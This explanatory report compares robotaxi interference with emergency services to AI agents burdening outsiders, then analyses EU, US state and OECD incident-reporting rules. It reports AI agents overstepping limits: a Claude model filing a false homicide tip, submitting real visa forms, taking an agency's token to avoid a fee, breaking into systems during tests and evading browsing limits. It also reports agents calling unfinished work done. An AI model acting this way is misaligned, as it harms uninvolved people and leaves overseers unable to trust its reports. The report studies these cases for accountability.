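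Most of the incidents came after the fix, so the cars had not stopped passing school buses, but the fix may still have reduced how often they did it. Waymo had widely installed the faulty software only in mid-September 2025, about two months before it finished the repair, while NHTSA's investigation stayed open for almost a year afterward. If there were 10 incidents in those two months and 20 in the next eight months of school, two-thirds would have come after the fix even though the monthly number had halved. The fleet also grew, and people may have looked harder for violations once the problem was well known.

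Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but someone must record a violation and issue a citation for it to be counted, and schools close for the summer. Austin had documented 19 violations by late November 2025, while Waymo's recall report linked 12 citations to the fault. Some of the difference may come from violations that led to no citation or had another cause.

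A company's own tests can show whether it has repaired the fault it found, but finding out whether the harm has stopped requires counting the same outcome before and after the repair, preferably with equipment the company doesn't control. Austin could do this because its buses already had cameras. Cameras on fire engines might serve the same purpose, although someone would have to decide which stopped cars had delayed the crew.

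### The letter of July 2026

NHTSA turned from school buses to emergency scenes on 8 July 2026, when its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless cars about interference with first responders. NHTSA listed blocked ambulances, cars that drove into emergency scenes, and failures to recognize or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison wrote that a driverless car that obstructed emergency crews was no longer "a minor software anomaly", and noted that human drivers who do so can face fines and even jail.

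Morrison called the inability to handle these scenes a "functional insufficiency", the ISO 21448 term for a shortcoming in a system that works as built. The letter does not cite the standard, so Morrison may have used the term more loosely. In either sense, a company can't answer the complaint by showing that no part malfunctioned, because a robotaxi can fail to recognize a fire hose even when every part works as intended.

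The letter also rejected the label "edge case", which engineers use for a rare or extreme situation. Applying that label to emergency scenes could make it easier for a developer to justify dealing with them later. San Francisco's 911 operators handle almost 2,800 calls on an average day. Many of those calls need no vehicle, and any one robotaxi may seldom meet a fire crew, but a large fleet in such a city will meet emergency vehicles frequently.

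The letter was legally weak. In *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026), the law firm Holland & Knight pointed out that the letter named no company, set no performance standard and was not a binding rule. NHTSA promised to schedule meetings by the end of July for developers to present their solutions. There seems to be no public account of what the companies proposed or whether NHTSA accepted it.

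On 30 July, the agency announced policies mainly intended to speed up the use of driverless vehicles. It invited public comment on emergency-responder interactions and remote assistance as part of its first guidance since 2017. It also allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years.

Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a bill that would require companies to run an emergency hotline that responds within 30 seconds and to act within two minutes on official notices to avoid an area. Both limits resemble California's. NHTSA would have two years to set minimum standards for how the cars support emergency crews, and could fine companies that broke the rules. These measures could shorten delays, but Fischer's summary includes no duty to report the delays that still happen.

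### Closed freeways

The first of Waymo's other recalls in 2026 was over flooded roads, because its cars could slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. According to NHTSA, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April while it worked on a permanent remedy.

The next problem was construction zones. One Waymo car drove past ramp-closure signs into a closed freeway zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, told a local television station that the car was going 70 miles per hour and that "no one was picking up", according to The Washington Times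 (2026).

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars may have either failed to recognize the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case, as with the school buses, a precaution against one danger led the car into another. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognized construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed cars down when they might be in one. Waymo also enabled its remote assistants to help more.

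Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June and finished the update four days later. But *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. A Waymo car also tried to pass police who were slowing freeway traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

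California's DMV then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the repeated entries into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide and filed a new recall. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, whereas the DMV had restricted Cruise in 2023 only after collisions. But the cars could have hit workers in those zones, and that danger is easier to recognize than the danger of delaying an ambulance.

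| Recall | Vehicles | What prompted it | Collisions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars drove on before the bus pulled in its stop arm | None | Software, completed 17 November 2025 |
| Construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 entries in Phoenix and the Bay Area | None mentioned | Software, completed 29 June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 incidents from 1 October to 9 November | None | No freeway driving while Waymo develops a fix |
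| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | A car lost sight of the officer directing it | One | Software, completed 6 November 2026 |

### Police hand signals

On the same day as the closed-lane recall, Waymo filed another for intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. The recall followed an incident in which a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer and there was a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals.

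Emergency crews had complained for years that they could not direct robotaxis by hand, but this recall followed a crash. It also seems to address a narrower problem than the one crews described. A car that keeps following an officer's instruction after it can no longer detect the officer will be safer at a busy intersection. That may not help with cars like those at Sixth and Guadalupe in Austin, which didn't respond to waving.

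## AI agents that burden people outside the task

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps with little human direction. It may search websites, fill in forms, write and run programs or send messages. Developers mostly judge an agent by how well it does its assigned task and whether it breaks rules. As with robotaxis, an agent may take up the time of people who are neither its operator nor its customer.

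In July 2026 an agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Neither the police nor the company running the agent noticed for ten weeks.

### How developers score agents

AI agents are most often scored on task success. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports that the best agents scored 98% on a test of 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. They lost most of the remaining points by misreading the screen, and they usually still reported the work as done. An agent loses a point for a wrong number in a spreadsheet, but the score does not include the time that someone in another office later spends finding the error.

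Developers also give a model harmful requests, such as to write a fraudulent email, and count how many it refuses. In other tests, they put an agent in an invented situation where it could reach its goal by cheating or doing something worse, and count how often it does.

A model can do very well on such a test and still cause other kinds of trouble. According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has received full marks on Anthropic's test of "agentic misalignment", meaning none of them resorted to blackmail. The false tip that Haiku 4.5 sent is consistent with this score because it didn't involve blackmail.

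Companies also monitor what their models do in use. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions, or individual responses. At that rate, a billion completions could include almost 100,000 such cases. The percentage also doesn't measure how much harm any of those cases did to anyone.

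| Score | What it counts | What it would show for the Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | Tasks completed correctly | Probably a success |
| Refusal | Harmful requests declined | Nothing, because nobody made a harmful request |
| Cheating or misconduct | Rules broken in test scenarios | Possibly nothing, because the instructions did not forbid sending forms |

Some of these tests involve harm to outsiders, such as blackmail. But they measure whether the agent misbehaved, not how many hours or dollars someone lost. The victims are usually fictional, so they lose no actual time.

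### The Philadelphia tip

Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen real web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, at 11:27 p.m., the model submitted a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police department collects tips from the public about open homicide cases.

The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case." Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the rest of the message, in which the model claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description of a suspect. The model included a request for the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields blank.

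Those blank fields may have started with a precaution, as Waymo's school bus fault did. Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. If the model left out a name and phone number to obey the rule on personal data, it also removed a detective's easiest way to discover that there was no witness.

Anthropic said the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". A person hired to try out websites would probably have known not to send a murder tip, even without a rule against it. A false tip is arguably destructive, but whoever wrote the instructions for a web-browsing agent was more likely thinking of deleted files.

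The tip did little damage. Police later found it flagged as spam in the site's records. It had never reached the Real-Time Crime Center, which would have vetted it, and no investigator spent time looking for the imaginary witness. The department did have to trace the submission, check its systems for a breach (it found no sign of one) and meet with the company. It has not published how many hours that took.

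### Ten weeks without anyone noticing

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and notified the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). A note in Anthropic's own report dates the notification to 8 October, when the company says it had finished its technical review. Anthropic and the police met that day, so the company may have given a first warning on the 7th and its full findings on the 8th.

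The police were no more likely to notice. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they did not know about the incident until Anthropic told them. The tip had been flagged as spam, which spared investigators from dealing with it but also made them unlikely to ask where it came from.

Anthropic had been searching its records that summer for more serious events. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 September, describes four cases in which the company's models broke into outside systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did in each run. The scan missed a group of transcripts containing the fourth case, which happened in January but was discovered only in August.

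The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found nothing else as severe as the four break-ins. By then the false tip was more than seven weeks old. It is unclear from Anthropic's account whether the search included the tip's transcript. If it did, filling in a public form is not a break-in, so a reviewer looking for break-ins could have read the transcript without flagging it.

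Outsiders can also miss much more intrusive behavior. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that two of the organizations affected by the break-ins had not noticed the activity. Tests run by other organizations can have such effects too. In a July 2026 evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude model's unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

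### What Anthropic and the police made of it

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) made the tip public on 9 October, along with other cases. It sorted them into four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a browsing tool. Anthropic said the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and considered them much less severe than the break-ins "from an alignment and security perspective".

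The ranking makes sense from that perspective. Anthropic thought the model had been producing example content, without trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, and nothing in its task gave it a reason to deceive the police. A model that lied to them deliberately would be more alarming, but a detective who received the tip would have lost just as much time either way.

The Philadelphia Police Department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". It accepted that its own safeguards had limited the effect, but said it was no less serious for an AI system to pose as someone with knowledge of a homicide. It also pointed out that unsolved cases involve grieving families, who are not in any of Anthropic's four categories.

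Anthropic shut down the testing process that had produced the tip and added a validation step for future tests. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior. These measures were substantial for a single form flagged as spam, but the company was also responding to the other cases.

Anthropic also built tools that blocked every case in the report in its tests. Testing them this way was sensible, but the results are weak evidence of what the tools will catch next, since Anthropic already knew about those cases when it built them. Waymo's first school bus repair had the same limitation. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed Anthropic's voluntary disclosure but said it showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification".

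### Twenty visa applications

In another case, disclosed by Anthropic, a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before the last step. The company did not name the site. Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, identifies it as the State Department's and reports that the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, after practice environments failed to load. That report is the only source for the count.

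Twenty forms are not many for a department that handles visas for the whole country. At 15 minutes each, they would take a clerk five hours, but they could take no time if the department's software discards incomplete applications. The dates are more worrying than the number, because if the problem first appeared in May and was still there in August, either nobody had noticed the first forms or nobody had fixed the cause.

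AI agents can also cost outsiders money. Bot Mutiny reports that during an Anthropic researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database "without paying the fee". The agency lost the fee, whose size is not public, but a measure of task success would count this as a good result because the researcher got the data.

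### Bug reports and web crawlers

The best figures on how much time outsiders lose come from an older problem, people sending AI-generated text to volunteers. Programmers who maintain free software invite the public to report security flaws. A chatbot can write a convincing report of a flaw that does not exist, and whoever receives the report has to check it.

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In July 2025 he wrote that curl was receiving about two security reports a week and that about a fifth of that year's reports were AI-generated junk. Only about 5% of all the reports described a genuine vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four members of the seven-person security team for half an hour to three hours each.

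Each bogus report therefore took between 1.5 and 12 hours of work. If curl received two reports a week and a fifth were bogus, it would get about 21 bogus reports a year and spend between 30 and 250 hours on them. Most of the team worked on curl only part-time, and some might have only three hours a week for it, which one bogus report could use up.

At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports, to remove one reason for sending junk. Stenberg has not rejected AI assistance altogether. In the autumn of 2025 he praised a researcher whose AI tools had found flaws that led to dozens of fixes. The difference from the junk reports was that someone competent had checked the results before passing them on.

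For websites, the problem is the number of automated visits. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that the bandwidth used to download its images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024. It attributed the growth largely to programs that collect material for AI models.

Bots made about 35% of Wikimedia's page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centers near its readers, which makes those pages cheap to deliver. People mostly read popular pages, while crawlers (programs that copy websites page by page) also fetch obscure ones, which must come from the main data centers. If both percentages measure requests in the same way, a bot's request was about three and a half times as likely as a person's to be among the most expensive.

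This traffic also uses capacity that Wikimedia keeps for sudden surges of readers. When former president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had more than 2.8 million views in a day. Wikimedia could handle that, but many people also played a long video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and pages loaded slowly for some users for about an hour. Wikimedia's engineers then found that bots had already raised the normal level of traffic, leaving less room for the surge.

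### What people asked for and what the system added

These cases are easy to lump together as harm done by AI, but people had asked for very different amounts of it.

| Case | What a person asked for | What the system added | Known cost to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia tip | Example tasks on random live web pages | The choice of a murder tip, and its false contents | Police time spent on the review, amount unknown |
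| Visa forms | Practice with forms, apparently not on a live site | 20 real submissions, by Cross's count | Unknown |
| curl reports | A security report to send in | Flaws that did not exist | 1.5 to 12 hours per report |
| Wikimedia crawlers | Copies of pages and images | Little or nothing | 65% of the most expensive traffic |

A crawler usually isn't an agent, because it mostly follows fixed rules and its owner decides how many pages it fetches. The curl reports also result mainly from human behavior, because a person decided to send each one without checking it. A website can reasonably ask a crawler's owner to slow down or pay. It is less clear what a company should do about an agent that sends a form nobody wanted it to send, apart from changing the model or removing its access to the live internet.

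Agents often take steps that nobody specified, which is part of what makes them useful. *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (Willison, 2026) describes a request to Claude Fable 5 to find out why a web page had an unwanted scrollbar. Willison left the computer for a few minutes and came back to find the agent opening browser windows, although the request had not mentioned browser automation. This was mostly fascinating on Willison's own machine, but an agent that takes unrequested steps on someone else's website may leave other people to clean up after it.

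Nobody told Claude to contact the police, but it was told to invent tasks on random live pages and carry them out. With enough pages, it was fairly predictable that one would contain a form where a made-up entry could waste a public employee's time. Anthropic could have prevented the false tip by changing the test, even if the model's judgment had stayed the same.

### How agents compare with robotaxis

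Robotaxis and AI agents can both burden a public service that had no part in the transaction, and the operator may see no sign of trouble. A robotaxi that blocks a ladder truck and then drives off has still completed its trip, and an agent that sends a false tip has still completed its example task. Anthropic's transcripts recorded what the model wrote, just as a car's logs record where it stopped, but nothing marked the entry as a problem until someone went looking.

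People who lose time to an AI agent usually have more trouble identifying it than they would a robotaxi. A fire crew can read the company's name on the door of the robotaxi in front of the station and photograph its license plate. The Philadelphia police had an anonymous message that could have come from anyone, and they found it only after Anthropic told them about it. Well-behaved crawlers send their name with each request, but other programs can send a false name or none, and an agent using an ordinary browser may look like any other visitor.

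Robotaxis also return to the same streets, so their mistakes happened repeatedly within one city. That let San Francisco's fire stations compare incidents and Austin keep a log. Anthropic's models caused trouble in places that included a police tip site in Philadelphia, a university server and a state agency's database. The people running them had no reason to be in contact with one another, and each saw at most one odd event.

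Software agents can repeat a burdensome action much more easily than robotaxis can. A robotaxi can block only one place at a time, and it took hundreds of cars to produce the 1,593 long stops during San Francisco's power outage. One agent running in a loop could send that many forms in an afternoon without any extra equipment. Many copies of a model can also make the same mistake at once, as Waymo's cars did at the dark traffic signals. A fault in one of every million transcripts would appear about 481 times in a collection the size of the one Anthropic searched.

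Most of these events do far less harm than a blocked ambulance. A website can discard a thousand junk forms automatically, but a fire crew has no such way to remove a parked car. These events can be a real loss for a volunteer with three hours a week, but an incomplete visa form is hardly as serious as a delayed response to a cardiac arrest. The danger would grow if agents began sending plausible messages to services that have to act on them, such as emergency dispatchers.

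People also send false tips, bad bug reports and half-finished applications, probably many more than agents do. Philadelphia's police have not published what share of their tips turn out to be false, so there is no baseline to compare the agent with. San Francisco's fire department also lacked a baseline for its robotaxi reports.

Harms from AI agents are in one way easier to count, because a company can search its old transcripts for a kind of harm it had not thought of at the time. Nobody can replay an ordinary night on a San Francisco street to find the ambulances that lost forty seconds. But the search is only possible if the company has kept the transcripts. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, the only trace of the false tip left to find on 28 September would have been an entry in a police spam folder.

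## How AI incident rules and taxonomies classify these harms

Anthropic voluntarily told the police and the public about the false tip. The main laws that require AI companies to report some incidents are the European Union's AI Act and three state laws, in California, New York and Illinois. The tip probably would not have counted as a reportable incident under any of these laws, and neither would most of what robotaxis have done to fire crews. The OECD and the AI Incident Database also sort incidents into categories, but they can't require anyone to report.

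### The EU's "serious incident"

Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, the official text of the AI Act's definitions, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these harms:

- **(a)** somebody's death, or serious damage to their health
- **(b)** a "serious and irreversible disruption" to how critical infrastructure is managed or operated
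- **(c)** a breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights
- **(d)** serious harm to property or the environment

The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name, has to report incidents. The duty applies only to "high-risk" systems, which are either products or safety components that other EU laws already regulate, or systems intended for sensitive uses such as hiring, border control and law enforcement.

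The European Commission's *Article 73* normally gives a provider 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody died, and 2 days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or broke EU law in a way that affected people in several countries. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

The European Commission had until 2 August 2025 to explain how it reads these terms. Its *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) came out that September and seems never to have become final. The draft sets a low bar for a "serious" disruption, since one of its examples is a disruption in "social and economic activities". It sets an extremely high bar for "irreversible", with examples such as contaminated water, patient records that nobody can restore, a lost satellite, and a rail junction that would take years to replace. A hundred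 robotaxis stalled across a city would disrupt social and economic activities, but the disruption probably wouldn't count as irreversible because tow trucks can clear them by morning.

Robotaxi companies don't have to apply this test. The Act leaves motor vehicles to the EU's vehicle-approval laws, which are listed in *Annex I* in an online copy of the Act from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. According to *Article 2* in the same copy, only a few of the Act's articles apply to AI systems in such products, and Article 73 isn't one of them.

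Sources disagree about when the reporting duty starts. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, probably explains the difference. It postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, including the rules that classify systems as high-risk, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it may formally apply already, but providers have no high-risk systems to report on while the classification rules are postponed.

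A separate duty covers the models behind AI agents. Companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. It is less clear which incidents count as serious, because Article 3 defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, according to the draft guidance. The guidance refers model providers to a code of practice and another set of guidelines.

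### The three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois use nearly identical definitions. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is any of four things:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training produces), or their modification or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialized
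- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident". The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or the equivalent of "murder, assault, extortion, or theft".

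A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some of the laws' duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but every frontier developer has to report incidents.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Mostly 1 January 2027 |
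| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | Same | Same |
| First public summary due | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

New York's dates come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Illinois's from MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened or has enough facts to reasonably believe it has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses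 the same reasonable-belief test. A large developer that fails to report can be penalized up to $1 million in California. In New York, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

None of these reporting deadlines starts until the company knows about the incident. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip and nine more to tell the police. A 72-hour rule that covered the tip would have cut the nine-day delay by about six days, but it wouldn't have made Anthropic find the tip any sooner.

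Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents in all three states, but the state offices must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. To report an incident, outsiders have to know that an AI system was involved, and the Philadelphia police didn't. The reports are exempt from public-records laws, so most people will see only the annual summaries, which combine the incidents and leave out names.

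### The OECD's incidents and hazards

The OECD's definitions are much broader, and the EU's draft guidance quotes them in full. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. The harms include injury, "disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure", violations of rights, and harm to "property, communities or the environment". An event that is only potentially harmful is an AI hazard.

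The OECD also defines a *serious* AI incident, under which a disruption to infrastructure counts only if it is "serious and irreversible", as in the AI Act. A citywide stall can therefore be an OECD incident without being a serious one. The AI Act doesn't define "incident" on its own or require anyone to report incidents that aren't serious.

The OECD's monitor collects news stories about AI and labels them automatically. Its page *Self-Driving Cars Disrupt Emergency Services and Raise Privacy Concerns in San Francisco* covers robotaxis' interference with fire crews and cites 66 occurrences in one year. The page's explanation, marked as AI-generated, is that disrupting emergency response "qualifies as harm to critical infrastructure management and operation". On this reading, robotaxis can cause an AI incident without hitting or injuring anyone.

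This is a reasonable reading, but the monitor doesn't apply it consistently. The harm types listed on the same page are physical injury, public interest and human rights, not infrastructure. OECD's *US Regulators Warn Self-Driving Car Companies Over Interference with Emergency Responders*, about NHTSA's July 2026 letter, also labels very similar events an incident, but it lists only "public interest" as the harm, and its explanation never mentions infrastructure. That explanation says the events "have caused or could cause harm", which blurs the OECD's own distinction between an incident and a hazard. The monitor also classed the disputed ambulance delay at Seventh and Harrison as a death.

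These harm types are a poor way to count blocked ambulances. The OECD warns that the monitor's content does not represent its official views, and news stories often lack the facts needed to choose a label.

Company reports could supply better facts. The OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025, with 29 criteria that governments can adapt to their own laws. The European Commission wants EU reporting to align with it, according to *AI Act* (2025), the page that announced the draft guidance. Shared criteria would make reports from different countries easier to compare, but they wouldn't add blocked ambulances to the data unless a law required companies to report them.

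### Codes in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database accepts an "alleged harm or near harm event" involving people, property or the environment. This low threshold makes sense for a public archive that imposes no duties on anyone. Researchers can attach several sets of codes to the same incident.

One set comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It separates tangible harm, such as an injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. For tangible harm, the annotator records whether it definitely happened, nearly happened, or was a more distant risk. The near-miss code is useful for robotaxis because it can cover an ambulance that arrives three minutes late with no known medical effect. But an annotator could argue that the delay itself was a harm, and the code doesn't include the number of minutes.

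A second set, called Goals, Methods, and Failures, covers the system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical failure that caused the incident. Annotators mark whether each entry is known or only likely, a more careful approach than Tandon and colleagues took in classifying robotaxi incidents. A third set, from MIT's AI Risk Repository, covers the area of risk, whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment.

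These codes are good for finding incidents with similar causes, but they can't add facts that the news coverage lacked. A fleet that blocks 40 streets may also get only one entry if one article describes all the blockages.

### Three events, tested

The table shows how each rule applies to three events, assuming that each event happens where the rule is in force. In the first, a robotaxi blocks an ambulance for a few minutes. In the second, a fleet stalls across a city for several hours and nobody is hurt. In the third, an AI agent sends the police a false tip.

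| Rule or scheme | Ambulance blocked for minutes | Fleet stalled across a city | False police tip by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 73 | No. Motor vehicles "do not fall under the AI Act's reporting regime" | No, for the same reason | No, because a general web agent is not "high-risk" |
| EU definition alone, if it covered every system | **Unclear.** Yes if the delay "indirectly" led to death or serious harm | No. The disruption is not "irreversible" | Probably not. It caused none of the listed harms |
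| California, New York and Illinois | No. Driving software is not a "frontier model" | No, for the same reason | No. It caused no "death or bodily injury" |
| OECD AI incident | **Unclear.** One ambulance may not be "critical infrastructure" | Probably yes, as "disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure" | **Unclear.** Possibly harm to "communities", otherwise at most a hazard |
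| OECD serious AI incident | **Unclear**, for the same reason as the EU definition | No. The disruption is not "irreversible" | No |
| AI Incident Database | Yes, at least as a "near harm event" | Yes | **Unclear.** It depends on whether wasted police time is a harm to "people" |

It is unclear whether the EU's draft guidance would cover a blocked ambulance, because of how it treats causation. The guidance accepts indirect causes, such as a system that wrongly rates a patient as low-risk, so that a doctor misses a condition. A blocked ambulance could lead to harm in much the same way. But the guidance also requires that the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without the incident.

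Deaths from typical cardiac arrests would almost never meet that test. By the Japanese figures, if a patient died after a robotaxi had delayed the ambulance by three minutes, the chance that the delay caused the death would be about 1%. A provider could honestly conclude in each case that its car probably wasn't responsible and never file a report, even though over thousands of such cases the delays would have caused dozens of deaths.

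Under the OECD definition, the answer depends on how much has to stop working before infrastructure counts as disrupted. The EU's definition of critical infrastructure includes any asset or system "necessary for the provision of an essential service". An ambulance service fits this fairly well, but disruption to one ambulance out of dozens is a harder case. The OECD monitor's San Francisco entry relied partly on the interference having happened repeatedly.

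The false tip killed nobody, damaged nothing and named no suspect whose rights it might have violated. It wasted some of a police department's time, which none of the laws lists as a harm. The EU's separate duty for general-purpose models might apply in principle, since what counts as a "serious incident" under it depends on other documents, but it's hard to see how a form in a spam folder would qualify.

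The state laws exclude both robotaxi events because the cars don't run on general-purpose frontier models. Even if they did, a stall without injuries would not be a critical safety incident. If the stall delayed an ambulance and the patient died, the classification would depend on whether the cars' failure was a "loss of control", a term the laws don't define.

### Severity and type of harm

The EU and OECD definitions start with the type of harm and then, for serious incidents, add a severity test. The citywide stall probably fits the OECD's infrastructure category, and it meets the draft guidance's test for a serious disruption. It is still excluded because the disruption must also be "irreversible". Even a week of blocked streets would be excluded, as long as nobody was seriously harmed.

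Other EU laws do not use that word. Under the EU's directive on critical entities, operators of essential services have 24 hours to notify authorities of incidents that "significantly disrupt" those services or could do so. If a city's ambulance service came under that directive, it might have to report a stalled robotaxi fleet while the company that owned the cars had no duty to report it under the AI Act.

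The state laws set their reporting thresholds mainly by how advanced the model is, what it did and how many people it hurt. They cover more than large disasters, since one injury is enough if a developer loses control of its model. A model that deceives its developer can also trigger a report before it harms anyone. That exception is well designed because it treats dangerous behavior as a warning sign. The laws don't list sending false information to the police as a reportable incident.

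Many small harms can also fall short of the catastrophic-risk threshold, which requires more than $1 billion in damage from "a single incident". At $100 an hour, $1 billion equals 10 million hours of work. If every bogus security report wasted 12 hours, the worst case at curl, reaching that total would take more than 800,000 reports. A lawyer would then have to show that the reports formed one incident and that lost working time counts as loss of property.

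### The case for high thresholds

California's legislators wrote a narrow law because they wanted to alert policymakers and the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also wanted quick reports so that the government could respond if a model developed capabilities that threatened the public. To respond in time, someone at the Office of Emergency Services has to read each report soon after it arrives, and a report about a stolen model shouldn't wait behind 500 reports about junk forms.

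A law that required a report on everything odd could produce an enormous number of reports. The first pass of Anthropic's transcript search alone selected 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and regulators would have needed an AI system to read that many reports. The Commission makes the same argument in its draft guidance, where it describes the focus on serious incidents as a filter against reports that need no action. NHTSA gave a similar reason for not collecting near misses.

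Clear thresholds also spare companies from guessing. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) says a key problem with the EU rules is that "serious" is hard to judge uniformly. A vaguer test would make uniform judgments even harder.

These are good arguments for a high threshold on urgent reports, but weaker ones for keeping no other record. The first objective in the Commission's draft guidance is an "early warning system" that lets authorities spot harmful patterns early, and early warnings are often minor individually. Waymo's school bus violations led to a federal investigation and a recall, but none would have been a serious incident under the AI Act's definition, assuming that no child was hurt and that a traffic violation doesn't count as a breach of fundamental rights.

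A high threshold also works badly for harms that are only visible across many cases, such as deaths from short delays. Even companies that carefully follow a case-by-case rule will miss those deaths. Regulators would need to know how many delays there were, and they could collect that total without a separate report on each one.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim draw on nine case studies from safety-critical industries. They treat the type of incident a system collects as a separate design choice from how far the risk must have materialized. A government could therefore collect near misses for one type of harm, such as obstructing emergency services, without lowering the threshold for every other type.

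### What investigators of agent incidents need

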